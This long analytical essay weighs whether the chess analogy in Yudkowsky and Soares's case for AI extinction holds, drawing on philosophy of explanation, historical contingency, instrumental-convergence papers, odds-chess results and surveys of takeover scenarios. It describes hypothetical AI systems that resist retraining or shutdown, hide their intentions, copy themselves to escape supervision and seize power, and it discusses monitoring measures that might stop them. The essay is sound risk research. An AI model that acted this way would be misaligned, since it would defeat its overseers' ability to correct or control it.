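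The result of a chess game can be much easier to predict than the moves. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated 2850, about Kasparov's peak, is expected to score 88% of the available points against a grandmaster rated 2500, with a draw counting as half a point. An amateur who had a 50% chance of guessing each of Kasparov's moves would guess forty in a row less than once in a trillion games.

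Yudkowsky's other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict which way the friend will turn at each junction, yet he is confident that they will arrive. Most predictions instead work forward from a known starting point, as when astronomers forecast the positions of the planets from where they are now. Some predictions can skip the intermediate steps. If a coin shows heads and turns over once a minute, it will show heads after a hundred minutes, but the same rule also gives its face at any minute in between. Yudkowsky can predict the destination without knowing the turns or the starting point, so he would be just as confident if his friend lived in another district. He does need to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a journey, and knows the city well enough.

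Such predictions work because agents correct their mistakes. Suppose the route has twelve junctions and the driver goes wrong at each one 5% of the time. If he follows a memorised list of turns without checking where he is, a single mistake makes him miss his destination, and he arrives 54% of the time. If he notices his mistakes and finds another way, he almost always arrives, perhaps a few minutes late. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* thinks this is unremarkable because every control system behaves this way. If a thermostat is set to 20°C, we can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on, because the thermostat adjusts the heating to offset changes in the weather and in the number of people there.

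Another commenter objected that a pinball ends up in the hole at the bottom of the machine whichever bumpers it hits, and gravity isn't intelligent. One reply is that if we knew how likely the ball was to go left or right at each bumper, we could work out that it would reach the bottom without supposing that anything was trying to get it there. This doesn't work for the chess game. If Yudkowsky simulated the game using his own guesses at both players' moves, he would get an even contest between two weak players. He predicts the result from Kasparov's record and wish to win, which his guesses about the moves leave out. A ball can also get stuck behind a faulty bumper, whereas a driver who meets a closed road will take a longer route.

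Equilibrium is a much larger target than the airport. In nearly all the ways of arranging the energy in the cup, the ice has melted, so no one has to aim for that result. The airport is a tiny part of the city, and a car that turned at random would be unlikely to stop there. To predict that an agent will bring about a particular rare result, we need to know what it is aiming at.

First, this kind of prediction can fail if we are wrong about the agent's goal. Yudkowsky says the result of the game is predictable "because I know, and understand, Kasparov's goals". If Kasparov had taken a bribe to lose, his skill would make his defeat more certain. If the friend secretly wanted Yudkowsky to stay another week, the friend's knowledge of the city would help him miss the airport convincingly. We can infer from an agent's great ability that it will probably achieve its goal, but not what the goal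 is.

The agent can also lack the means. Suppose a room loses 100 watts for every degree it is warmer than the air outside, and its heater supplies 2,000 watts. The heater can keep the room at most 20 degrees warmer than the outdoors, so when it is −5°C outside, the room will not get above 15°C, whatever the thermostat setting. Finally, another agent may be working against the first. Mr. G wants to win too, and the prediction works only because he is weaker than Kasparov. If he were as good, Kasparov's expected score would be 50%. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this fourth mechanism when they compare AI to a chess engine, and it is a further question whether the comparison holds for an AI whose goals nobody knows.

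### Explanations that leave out the route

Philosophers have examined the same pattern in explanations of events that have already happened. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit's *In Defense of Explanatory Ecumenism* (1992) rejects the natural assumption that, other things being equal, a more fine-grained explanation is better. Under that assumption, an account that left out the route would just be unfinished. A well-known example from Alan Garfinkel's *Forms of Explanation* (1981) helps to show why Jackson and Pettit reject it.

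A fox has eaten a rabbit. We could explain this by saying that the rabbit came within reach of that fox at that moment, or that there were a lot of foxes about. The first explanation, though it sounds more exact, suggests that the rabbit would still be alive if it had gone another way, which is probably false in a wood full of foxes. Suppose there are twenty foxes and each independently has a 15% chance of catching the rabbit within a month. The rabbit's chance of being caught is 96%. Without the fox that caught it, the chance would still be 95%. With only two foxes, removing one would cut the chance from 28% to 15%, and the rabbit's route would matter a great deal.

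Garfinkel argues that the two explanations answer different questions. One question is why this fox ate the rabbit at this time, rather than another fox at another time. The other is why the rabbit was eaten at all, rather than surviving. Someone may be able to answer the second question with no idea how to answer the first, so asking her which fox it was changes the subject. To answer the second, though, she does need to know how many foxes there are.

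Jackson and Pettit add an account of how a general fact can explain an event that some particular thing caused. In their example, someone boils water in a sealed glass flask, and the flask cracks because a particular molecule, or group of molecules, strikes its weakest point and breaks the bonds there. It is also true that the flask cracks because the water is boiling. Jackson and Pettit call this second explanation a program explanation. The boiling ensures that some molecule will hit the glass hard enough, much as a computer program ensures that certain things will happen in the machine without doing the electrical work itself. A process explanation, which identifies the molecule, gives more information about what actually happened. The program explanation shows that the flask would have cracked even if that molecule had been elsewhere. They think we should want both kinds of explanation,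 which is why they call their view "ecumenism".

Someone who can't name the molecule may still know why the flask cracked. "The water was boiling" explains the crack because we know what boiling does to the pressure inside a sealed flask and how much pressure the glass can take. But if someone told us only that the flask was in a dangerous state that would lead to cracking in one way or another, we still wouldn't know why it cracked.

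Explanations of this sort are common in science. Angela Potochnik holds in *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations* that any account of explanation has to make sense of the widespread use of equilibrium explanations. The usual example is the biologist R. A. Fisher's explanation of why so many species have about as many males as females. Suppose 200 males and 800 females produce 1,000 young. Each of the young has one father and one mother, so the average male has five offspring and the average female has 1.25. Parents with a heritable tendency to produce sons will therefore have more grandchildren, and the tendency will spread until males are no longer scarce. The reverse happens if females are scarce. We can explain the equal numbers without knowing the population's history, but we do need to know that sons and daughters take about the same parental resources to produce and that the young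 find mates throughout the population. The second condition fails in some species of wasp, where brothers compete with one another to mate with their own sisters, and mothers produce far more daughters than sons.

Kim Sterelny, a philosopher of biology, has named the two styles of explanation. An actual-sequence explanation traces the events that led to the result. A robust-process explanation shows that the result would have come about even if many of those events had gone differently, which is a claim about things that didn't happen. Biologists can test such claims by watching many populations, and chemists can mix the same substances again, but historians have only one past to study.

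### Contingency in history

The outbreak of the First World War is a standard test case. In June 1914 a group of conspirators in Sarajevo set out to kill Archduke Franz Ferdinand and nearly failed. One lost his nerve when he saw a policeman, and another threw a bomb that bounced off the archduke's car. Later the driver took a wrong turn and stalled while trying to reverse, a few feet from Gavrilo Princip, who shot the archduke. The psychologist Trevor Harley (2014), in *History lessons*, asks what would have happened if the car hadn't stalled. On what he calls the inertial view of history, small events barely change its course, so the war would have come at about the same time anyway. On the chaotic view, a small change could have led to a quite different century.

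Harley thinks whether an outcome can be predicted without knowing the route depends on the case. He borrows the idea of an attractor, a state towards which a system tends from many starting points, and adds that in history the attractors change with time. As an example of a broad attractor, he cites Jared Diamond's argument that Eurasia's long east–west axis let farming spread through similar climates, which made it likely that some Eurasian society would become dominant. For 1914, the evidence is mixed. Historians have pointed out that the armies' plans depended on railway timetables, which made mobilisation very hard to stop once it had begun. But even after the assassination, it took a long series of diplomatic accidents and blunders to bring about a world war.

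An article from the American Historical Association on counterfactual history allows that the First World War might have broken out anyway, "sooner or later", if Princip had failed. This is a claim about an absorbing state, since a world war can't be undone once it has happened. Suppose that without the assassination the hazard of a general European war had been 10% a year. If it had stayed there, the chance of war within ten years would have been 65%. If tensions had eased and the hazard had shrunk by a fifth each year, the chance that war would ever break out would have been about 40%. These figures are invented, but they show that a historian who says "sooner or later" has to argue that the tension of 1914 would have lasted.

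Yemima Ben-Menahem's *Historical Contingency* (1997) defines an outcome as more contingent the more sensitive it is to initial conditions, and more necessary the less sensitive it is. Suppose two processes each start from a pair of points one millimetre apart. In the first, the gap doubles at every step, and after twenty steps the points are more than a kilometre apart. In the second, the gap halves at every step, and after twenty steps it is about a millionth of a millimetre. Neither process involves chance, and in both each step fully causes the next. But the end point of the first is highly contingent in Ben-Menahem's sense, while that of the second is close to necessary.

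Her definition separates causation from inevitability, which people often confuse. Every event in the story of Sarajevo had a cause, but that doesn't make the war inevitable. *Contingentism and Inevitabilism in History of Science*, a chapter of a thesis from Leiden University, makes a related point about chance. Whether we were bound to end up where we are depends on whether all or most of the possible paths converge on the present, and they may or may not converge whether or not the world contains real randomness. Ben-Menahem's definition also lets a historian speak of a tendency in events without assuming that history has a purpose.

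It makes necessity a matter of degree, and the degree depends on what we count as the same outcome. In a later chapter, *Historical Necessity and Contingency* (2009), Ben-Menahem connects necessity with how we describe an event. "A war between European powers in the early twentieth century" may have been hard to avoid, while "the war that began in the summer of 1914" depended on a driver's mistake. Forecasters also choose how broadly to describe an outcome. A broad enough description can make almost any prediction safe, but evidence for the broad version doesn't carry over to a narrower one. For example, showing that a technology will change the world profoundly doesn't show that it will kill everyone.

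In *Contingency and History* (2016), Sterelny compares a set of historical cases and finds that one important source of contingency is command-and-control institutions, such as a state in which a few people can give orders to everyone else. He finds a source of robustness in processes that involve a whole population and that fairly stable institutions hold in place. This fits the mechanisms above. When millions of couples each decide how many children to have, their individual quirks largely cancel out, and no single couple can reverse the trend. But if one ruler decides whether to mobilise an army, his quirks can determine the outcome. So the more an outcome depends on the decisions of a few governments or companies, the less a forecaster can rely on general trends to predict it.

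### A checklist

Before accepting that an outcome is predictable though the route to it is not, we can check three things:

1. There is a known mechanism of convergence. Somebody can say what brings different routes to the same end and how it works, as the physicist can for the ice cube.
2. There is evidence that the mechanism operates over nearly all starting points. A marble will roll to the bottom of a bowl from anywhere inside the rim, but this is no guide to where it will go if we drop it outside.
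3. No actor is both able and motivated to interrupt the process. Anyone could lift the ice cube out with a spoon, but nobody has a reason to.

The second item is easy to overstate. If someone shows us ten routes that end in the same place, we have learned about only ten starting points, which may have come to mind because they lead there. A general law, or a large sample that nobody selected for its results, is much stronger evidence. It also matters which starting points are realistic, because a mechanism that fails in only 1% of conceivable cases is no use if the real world is one of those cases.

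In human affairs the third item is often the hardest to satisfy. By the 1980s atmospheric scientists could predict that the ozone layer would go on thinning if industry kept releasing chlorofluorocarbons, and they didn't need to know which factories or spray cans the gas would come from. The mechanism was real and operated almost wherever people released the gas. But governments had the power to stop the emissions and a reason to do so. In 1987 they agreed to limit them, and later they phased the chemicals out almost completely. The scientists had not been wrong, because they had predicted continued thinning only if the emissions continued.

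When the mechanism is an agent with a goal, the third item requires comparing its strength with its opponent's. Mr. G has every reason to stop Kasparov from winning, and the whole game in which to try. We can still predict that Kasparov will win if we have good evidence that Mr. G can't stop him.

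## Whether the chess argument carries over to superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares make the chess comparison in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on their book's website. They use Stockfish 17, a chess program far stronger than any human player, instead of Kasparov. They think the same reasoning holds for AIs that act in the real world, so that as these AIs get smarter, their actions become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that they will reach "whatever destination they were steering toward".

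They add that a surprising move by a much stronger player should worry its opponent. If Stockfish gives up its queen and you can't see why, you should conclude that you have missed something about the position and are probably in trouble, though you would think your chances had improved if a beginner did the same. But you can draw that conclusion only because you know Stockfish is trying to win. If an AI with unknown aims does something baffling, it may be taking a clever step towards the goal you had guessed, pursuing a different goal, or making a mistake.

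### The missing goal

We know that a chess engine's goal is to win, but Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a mature AI's goals are practically impossible to predict. *The Problem*, an introduction to the danger published by their institute, MIRI, explains that training an AI towards a target tends to produce a system that pursues "unpredictable proxies" of the target. Natural selection favoured people who reproduced, for example, but it gave us a taste for sugar and fat, which was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. The chess argument implies that a superintelligence will probably get what it wants, and MIRI's account of training implies that we don't know what that is. Together these don't yet imply that anyone dies, because a superintelligence that wanted people to flourish would be just as hard to stop.

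Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise a similar objection, asking how we could know the goal of a very intelligent AI. They see no reason to expect that programmers will write a goal into future AI, where we could read it. If the system learned its goal, we would have to find out what it learned. For example, a robot that has been good at finding a red square in a maze may turn out to have red floors as its goal, and may start painting the ground once it has paint. If "goal" just means what the system tends to bring about, we would have to predict its behaviour before we could say what its goal was.

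Matthew Barnett, who has worked on forecasting AI progress, raised other questions when somebody put the Stockfish example to him. He asked why building an artificial general intelligence would mean playing a zero-sum game against it, in which one side can gain only what the other loses, and why there would be just two players, with all the humans on one side and all the AIs on the other. He also asked whether the AI wants to win, whether it is an agent at all, and what winning means. An AI could win by ending up with more resources than humans have or by killing everyone, and these outcomes are very different for humans. Barnett thinks the comparison looks much weaker once somebody fills in these details.

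### What has to be true

Instrumental convergence is meant to show that we can predict the outcome without knowing the AI's goal, because nearly any goal, pursued hard enough, would use up what humans need to live. MIRI gives the example of an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill. A person standing in the way is an obstacle, as a wall would be, and so is anyone who might give the AI a different goal.

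For this to work, four things have to be true:

1. The AI has lasting goals about the state of the world.
2. For nearly all the goals it might have, the best way to achieve them conflicts with human survival.
3. Its advantage over us is large enough for it to win that conflict.
4. Nobody prevents it from winning, whether with better safeguards or with the help of other AIs.

Stockfish's programmers gave it a goal, the rules of chess make that goal incompatible with its opponent's, and the opponent isn't allowed to unplug it. So Stockfish's record is evidence about what a large advantage can do, but the argument's other premises need separate support.

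### Lasting goals

MIRI uses Stockfish as an example here too. The program plays every opponent at full strength. If an opponent blocks its plan, it immediately finds another, and it prepares for obstacles that haven't yet appeared. MIRI argues that any AI able to complete long and difficult tasks in a surprising world would have to behave this way, because such tasks consist largely of finding ways round obstacles. There is commercial demand for such systems. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus's (2025) Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, notes that businesses are already trying to build AI agents that act more autonomously.

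The chess engine Stockfish considers only legal chess moves, so it doesn't try to bribe its opponent or take over more computers, though either might help it win. A system can therefore pursue a goal relentlessly within one domain and ignore everything outside it. A superintelligence could, by definition, plan across every domain, but it's a further claim that it would use this ability to pursue a single goal.

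Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that many useful systems would not look for every possible way to achieve a result. She describes "weak pseudo-agents", which make some result more likely in a range of circumstances without such a search. A household robot might follow a huge number of rules about where to move its hands in which room, and keep the house tidy without ever thinking about improving itself. A cleverer system might plan and forecast like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, but never consider inventing a technology to control shoppers' brains. Grace also points out that only long-term goals make it worth taking over the world. A player who cares most about winning the timed game in front of her shouldn't use the time to gather resources for playing better in future.

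One of Grace's readers replied that competition would favour the more dangerous design, because an AI told to accumulate money will earn more than one told to behave like a human investor. Another thought short time horizons would offer little protection against a fast AI. If it thought a thousand times faster than a person, it could do almost three years' thinking in a day, though its factories and experiments might not speed up as much. These replies give more reason to think that somebody will build an AI with ambitious, lasting goals than that almost every superintelligence would have them.

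Writers also disagree about whether an AI would keep the goals it started with. MIRI expects it to resist any change to its goals, because a change would make its present goals less likely to be achieved. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that has dropped a goal isn't failing to pursue any goal it still has. Even if they are right, training might produce systems that resist changes to their goals anyway, so their argument removes one reason to expect this behaviour but doesn't rule it out.

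### Conflict across nearly all goals

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad separates three claims that are often confused. The first is that power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them. A stronger claim is that many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power. The strongest is that they would be likely to pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The argument for catastrophe depends on the strongest claim, which does not follow from the first. For example, money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

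An AI might have no such scruples, but Thorstad argues that someone has to show that misalignment would be that severe. An AI that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. He also thinks language models understand morality well enough to avoid the crudest misreadings of an instruction. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused. This is weak evidence about what a superintelligence would do because, as MIRI observes, an AI can answer an ethics test the way its developers want without having human values.

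Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tests the convergence thesis with decision theory. He imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires we know nothing about, and treats those desires as a random draw. Sia assigns a number D(W) to each way the world might turn out, W, according to how well it satisfies her. Each number is drawn independently, and none is expected to be higher than any other. She then chooses the act A with the highest expected utility:

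EU(A) = sum over all W of D(W) × P(W if she does A)

Under these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to choose either of two options, whatever they are. Gallow finds some biases when she has more options or a series of choices. If the numbers come from a normal distribution, she is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. In one of his examples with three acts, she has a 38% chance of choosing the most predictable act and a 29% chance of choosing the least predictable.

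She also tends to keep her desires. Suppose she will get prize *a* if she changes them, and can choose between *a* and *b* if she keeps them. She might care about the change itself, so she has three outcomes to compare: *a* with changed desires, *a* with her old ones, and *b* with her old ones. If their values all come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the best, so she will change her desires only a third of the time.

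Finally, Sia tends to choose options that leave her more choices later. If she is offered a different prize each day and the game ends when she takes one, she will probably wait on the first day, because a later prize is probably better. The probability that she waits is 80% with five prizes and 99% with a hundred. Gallow shows that this bias need not favour staying alive. If Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives, the bias favours Russian roulette, even though each round carries a one-in-six chance of death.

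Gallow concludes that the thesis contains some truth but is "mostly false". He warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but not at all likely to say either. So even if Sia were more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, it wouldn't follow that she probably would.

This is a serious problem for anyone who infers extinction from randomly chosen goals alone. But Gallow's result depends on how he represents desires and options. Because he draws the value of each world independently, a Sia who loves a world with a million paperclips is no more likely than average to love one with a million and one. Goals that come from training presumably have more structure. He also treats exterminating humanity and dancing the Macarena as separate options. Yudkowsky and Soares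 could reply that an AI that wants as much dancing as possible would turn everything it could reach into dancing machines, and would kill us in the process. If Sia has a thousand equally likely plans, the risk of extinction is 0.1% if only one kills everyone, but 90% if 900 do so as a side effect. We can't learn from Gallow's theorems which case is more like ours, because that depends on how many of an AI's likely goals involve maximizing something.

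In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly defends the thesis against both Gallow and Thorstad. He finds that power is a convergent goal in a precise sense, but that we often can't rank an agent's options by how much power they give without knowing something about its final goals. Suppose one option lets an agent choose between outcomes *a* and *b*, while another lets it choose between *c* and *d*. Which option is better depends on the agent's goals. A third option that lets it choose any of the four is at least as good as either for every possible goal, provided that the agent gives up nothing else to take it.

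According to Tarsney, the thesis therefore predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Extending the example shows why. With four outcomes, half of all agents already have their favourite among *a* and *b*, so they gain nothing from being able to choose *c* or *d*. With a thousand outcomes, only one agent in 500 has its favourite among the first two, and almost all the others would gain from a free choice. Tarsney doesn't endorse the whole case for catastrophe. He assumes that agents maximise expected utility, and he is unsure how hard it will be to train the desire for power out of them.

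Gaining power usually takes effort. Grace uses herself as an example. She would like some good romance, and she accepts that ruling the universe would probably help, but she doesn't spend her time trying to conquer it. She considers it an empirical question whether a takeover would be so much easier for an AI that it became the best way to achieve most goals.

Suppose an AI could achieve 60% of its goals by working within human society, while trying to seize power would achieve all of them if it succeeded and none if it failed. It would do better by trying only if its chance of success was above 60%. An AI whose goal was to fill the galaxy with paperclips might achieve less than 1% of that goal within society, so a small chance of success would be enough. But an AI whose goal was to raise Amazon's market share within the law, one of Grace's examples, would have much less to gain from a takeover.

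The premise about conflict depends partly on the premise about advantage, because an AI that was almost certain to win would have a reason to take over for the sake of nearly any goal that human society didn't already satisfy. This is probably Yudkowsky and Soares's best reply to Grace. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says that a takeover would have few drawbacks for a superintelligence is already assuming something about its desires. The superintelligence might, for instance, want to avoid harming people.

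Grace also thinks that AIs trained to have human-like goals might end up close enough to us. Yudkowsky has argued that leaving a single component out of human values, such as our dislike of boredom, could make the future worthless. Grace compares this to drawing a face without a nose. A child might leave out the nose, but image generators trained on photographs almost never do. A reader objected that we can easily see whether a generated face is right, whereas an AI has to learn our values from behaviour that often fails to live up to them. Kraus adds that MIRI's comparison with evolution leaves out an important difference, which is that evolution had no engineers overseeing it who could pause it, test the results and make changes.

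### Chess with a piece missing

Even if a superintelligence had reason to fight us, it would begin with far fewer resources, because people control the power stations, factories and armies. In chess at odds, the stronger side starts with fewer pieces, so we can measure how much skill it takes to overcome a material disadvantage.

*When do brains beat brawn in chess* describes an experiment by an amateur with an Elo rating of about 1100. The post puts the amateur's chance of beating Stockfish 14 with equal pieces at one in 1.3 million, which corresponds to a gap of about 2,450 rating points. When Stockfish played without a rook, the amateur took about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to win. We would expect one win in fifty games from a gap of slightly under 700 points, so the rook was worth very roughly 1,800 points to this player, which was still not enough to make the match even.

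Stockfish is not designed to play at a disadvantage. Volunteers have adapted Leela Chess Zero, another very strong engine, to do so, with much better results. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that finding the best moves matters less in odds chess than creating and maintaining tension, even if the engine has to sacrifice more material. He found that over one month, Leela scored 92% in games it started without a knight, against opponents with an average rating of 2389.

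Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports a stricter test, with prize money and safeguards against cheating. The players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved at blitz speed. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports a public challenge in which Leela gave up its queen and its opponent gave up only a knight. The first row of the table below comes from the tournament, and the second from Leela's online games against grandmasters in the world's top 50. The last column is Leela's performance rating, roughly the rating of a player who would have scored 50% against it.

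| Leela's handicap | The human's time | Leela's wins, draws and losses | Average human rating | Leela's performance rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18, 8, 5 | 2166 | 2321 |
| Rook | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 39, 11, 9 | 2714 | 2909 |
| Queen for knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | More than 400 games in all | Not given | 2582 |

In Jerusalem, no player with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by Stockfish, beat Leela at rook odds. In the queen-for-knight challenge, several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, won 20–14. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs the bots on his home computers, is sure that Leela's results would get noticeably worse with each extra minute on the clock.

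These results show that a skilled player can overcome some handicaps that look hopeless, but that others are too large. It is safe to predict that the stronger player will win when the sides start equal, but at rook odds the result depends on how good the human is and how long she has to think. The difference between blitz and slow games at that handicap was almost 600 rating points. Engines can also overcome larger handicaps as they improve. According to Leela Chess Zero, a person now has to be close to international master strength just to break even in blitz against a Leela bot that starts without its queen.

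Chess games played at piece odds don't show how intelligent an AI would need to be to defeat humanity, because nobody knows how many factories or soldiers are equivalent to a rook. Some differences between chess and the world favour the AI. Chess players can see the whole board and know that a game is in progress, but an AI could hide its intentions and wait until it was stronger. Other differences favour us. Humans could ask thousands of others for help or switch off the computer, and a chess player can't do either. Leela's team also had plenty of chances to improve their bots, which had played over a million games by December 2025, whereas an AI planning to take over the world might have only one real attempt, though it could rehearse parts of it in simulation. MIRI emphasises that humanity, too, has to solve many alignment problems on the first critical try.

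### Advantage and prevention outside chess

Yudkowsky and Soares compare a war against superintelligence to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. The cavalry would certainly lose, because the other side would have two centuries of extra technology and an industrial economy behind it, not because the cavalry were less intelligent. The comparison shows what would happen once an AI had such weapons, but not how it would get them.

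Grace thinks human power comes mostly from shared knowledge and cooperation. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann working on it. So an AI somewhat smarter than any one person shouldn't be expected to outdo a whole society. Grace grants that AIs might be better than people at absorbing knowledge and coordinating with one another. Grace's objection is also much weaker against a superintelligence "smarter than humanity collectively", which is how Yudkowsky and Soares describe the most advanced stage. It is more relevant to the period before that stage, when people might still be able to intervene.

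A superintelligence's advantage over us is limited by how much room there is to improve on human performance. MIRI notes that the program AlphaGo Zero took three days to go from knowing nothing about Go to far surpassing every human player. But no one can beat a competent player at tic-tac-toe, and Grace suspects that even a very intelligent AI couldn't predict the weather much further ahead than we can. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to learn a great deal from existing data and to use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that this could greatly speed up research, but thinks that inventing microscopic self-replicating factories, as Sable does, might still be hard.

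Kraus also suggests several ways people could have stopped Sable. Its makers could have worried more when it began thinking in a language they couldn't read, and they could have made its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) harder to steal. Cheaper AIs could have read its memories and messages for signs of a plot. By the time a superintelligence exists, there may be billions of other capable AI agents with their own reasons to stop any one system from taking over, which makes Barnett's question about the number of players more pressing. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that we wouldn't know how to keep those agents on our side, and that they might cooperate with one another and exclude us. Kraus answers that we might not need to align them perfectly to prevent that.

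Earlier AIs might also help us align later ones. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI we can test safely operates under different conditions from one that could kill us, so relying on the earlier tests would be like trusting a Mars probe that engineers had tested only on Earth. Their objection is a good reason to doubt that a method will keep working indefinitely. But Kraus says they don't make clear why they expect so sharp a difference between the two kinds of AI. If abilities improve gradually, each generation may be similar enough to the last for the tests to remain useful. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that humanity responds badly to shocks, a claim that Kraus thinks would take a book to assess.

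### Losing control, losing power and dying out

The premises can support three conclusions of increasing strength, and a reader who accepts the first need not accept the others.

| Conclusion | What it requires | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| **Loss of control:** people can no longer correct the AI or switch it off | The AI has lasting goals that correction would threaten, and it can evade the people running it | Whether a useful superintelligence would have to have such goals |
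| **Permanent disempowerment:** people never regain control of their future | The AI also has a reason to take power over everyone, and can keep it despite resistance from people and other AIs | Whether a takeover would be worth the cost for most goals, and how large an advantage it would take |
| **Extinction:** everyone dies | The AI also has a reason to kill us, or uses up what we need because it doesn't care whether we live | Whether almost every AI that took power would be hostile or completely indifferent |

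Gallow's finding that Sia tends to keep her desires somewhat supports the first conclusion, because an agent that wants to keep its desires may resist being switched off and retrained. It supports the others much less, since an AI could resist correction by copying itself somewhere safe, without trying to rule anyone.

Disempowerment need not lead to extinction either. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that states seek power without obliterating all their competitors, perhaps because they place at least a modest value on the welfare of foreigners. An AI that could collect the Sun's light in space would also lose very little by leaving us the Earth's share, which is about one part in two billion. But it would have to care about us at least slightly to give up even that. And before it could build in space, it would depend on the same land and energy as we do, and might find it easier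 to kill its opponents than to govern them.

The prediction of extinction therefore requires that almost no superintelligence built with present methods would care even a little about human survival. Yudkowsky and Soares can argue that very few possible goals include concern for people, so an unpredictable process would almost never produce it. As with the lottery, though, counting the possibilities is a good guide only if they are about equally likely. Developers train today's language models on vast amounts of human writing and reward them for behaviour that people approve of, which should make some concern for people more likely than it would be in a random draw. Nobody yet knows whether any of that concern would survive in a superintelligence.

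## How many separate routes to extinction have been shown

Yudkowsky and Soares say on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that they didn't have the time or space to write ten or a hundred stories, which might have been more convincing than Sable's alone. The three alternative beginnings they sketch all lead to much the same story, in which AIs become able to push humanity aside and then do so. Evidence that many separate routes end in extinction has to come from people who have tried to list the routes or check them.

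### A catalogue of takeovers

Kaj Sotala, a researcher on long-term AI risk, complained in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018) that most discussion followed one scenario, in which a research group builds an artificial general intelligence that becomes superintelligent, escapes from its creators and takes over the world. Sotala accepts that this could happen but thinks it is a mistake to concentrate on it. *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, the paper he was summarising, divides the scenario into questions and gives several possible answers to each.

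Sotala asks how much power an AI would need to cause a catastrophe. A decisive strategic advantage would let it dominate the world completely, but he argues that a major strategic advantage, one just large enough to threaten human society, could also be enough. He then considers how an AI could become that capable. Far more computing power might be available than the first such system needs, so that it could expand at once. AIs might design faster hardware and so think faster, or they might improve their own intelligence. Alternatively, many AIs might gain power together as people handed them more and more of the economy. Sotala also asks when an AI would turn against humanity, how it would come to act independently, and how many AIs there would be. Some of the dangerous abilities he discusses could appear well before superintelligence.

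These alternatives aren't mutually exclusive. In an earlier series of posts, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), Sotala notes that an AI that had gradually gained a lot of power could still find a way to make itself far more powerful.

A catalogue like this can make the number of routes look larger than it is. Suppose a disaster requires an AI to become dangerously capable, escape human supervision and turn against us, and that each of these three stages could happen in three independent ways, each with a 30% chance. That makes 27 combinations, each with a 2.7% chance (0.3³). Treating them as 27 independent routes would put the chance of disaster at 52%. But the combinations share stages, so they tend to fail together. The chance of any one stage happening is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, so the chance of all three happening is only 28%. Adding more ways of escaping supervision could never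 raise the total above about 43%, because the other two stages would still have to happen.

### What researchers expected in 2020

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) asked specialists which routes they found most likely. It went to 135 researchers at the leading organisations in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 replied. Alexander explains in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* that earlier surveys had asked wider groups of AI experts how likely a catastrophe was. This one asked respondents to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe and to say how likely each of several scenarios was to have been responsible.

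The survey named five scenarios. In the first, a single superintelligence takes over. In the second, many AIs gain influence and eventually use it against us. The third is a slow drift in which AIs pursue targets that are easy to measure instead of what people want. The fourth is a war that AI makes possible or worse, and the fifth is deliberate misuse of AI. The researchers who responded disagreed with one another, but on the whole they gave the five scenarios broadly similar probabilities and left a substantial share for causes that weren't on the list.

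This is some evidence that informed people took more than one route seriously, but not that the routes converge. The survey is now old, and its respondents had mostly chosen to work on these dangers. Because the question assumed a catastrophe, someone who thought catastrophe almost impossible and someone who thought it certain could have given identical answers. The survey also covered existential catastrophe in general, which includes many futures in which people survive. A commenter objected that it combined the danger of using AI too much with the danger of using it too little, and one of its authors replied that humanity could have avoided either catastrophe by making different decisions about AI. That definition is reasonable, but it groups together futures that have little else in common. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* also notes that its scenarios may not be mutually exclusive,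 so a respondent who expected a misaligned AI to start a war would have had to decide where to count it.

### Whether anything could kill everyone

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2025 report from the American research institute RAND, examines whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and they began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed. A single convincing scenario would refute that hypothesis.

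This test is very demanding because, Vermeer says, a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. To reduce eight billion people to 4,000, a disaster would have to kill 99.99995% of them. The team applied the test to nuclear war, engineered disease and the deliberate heating of the planet.

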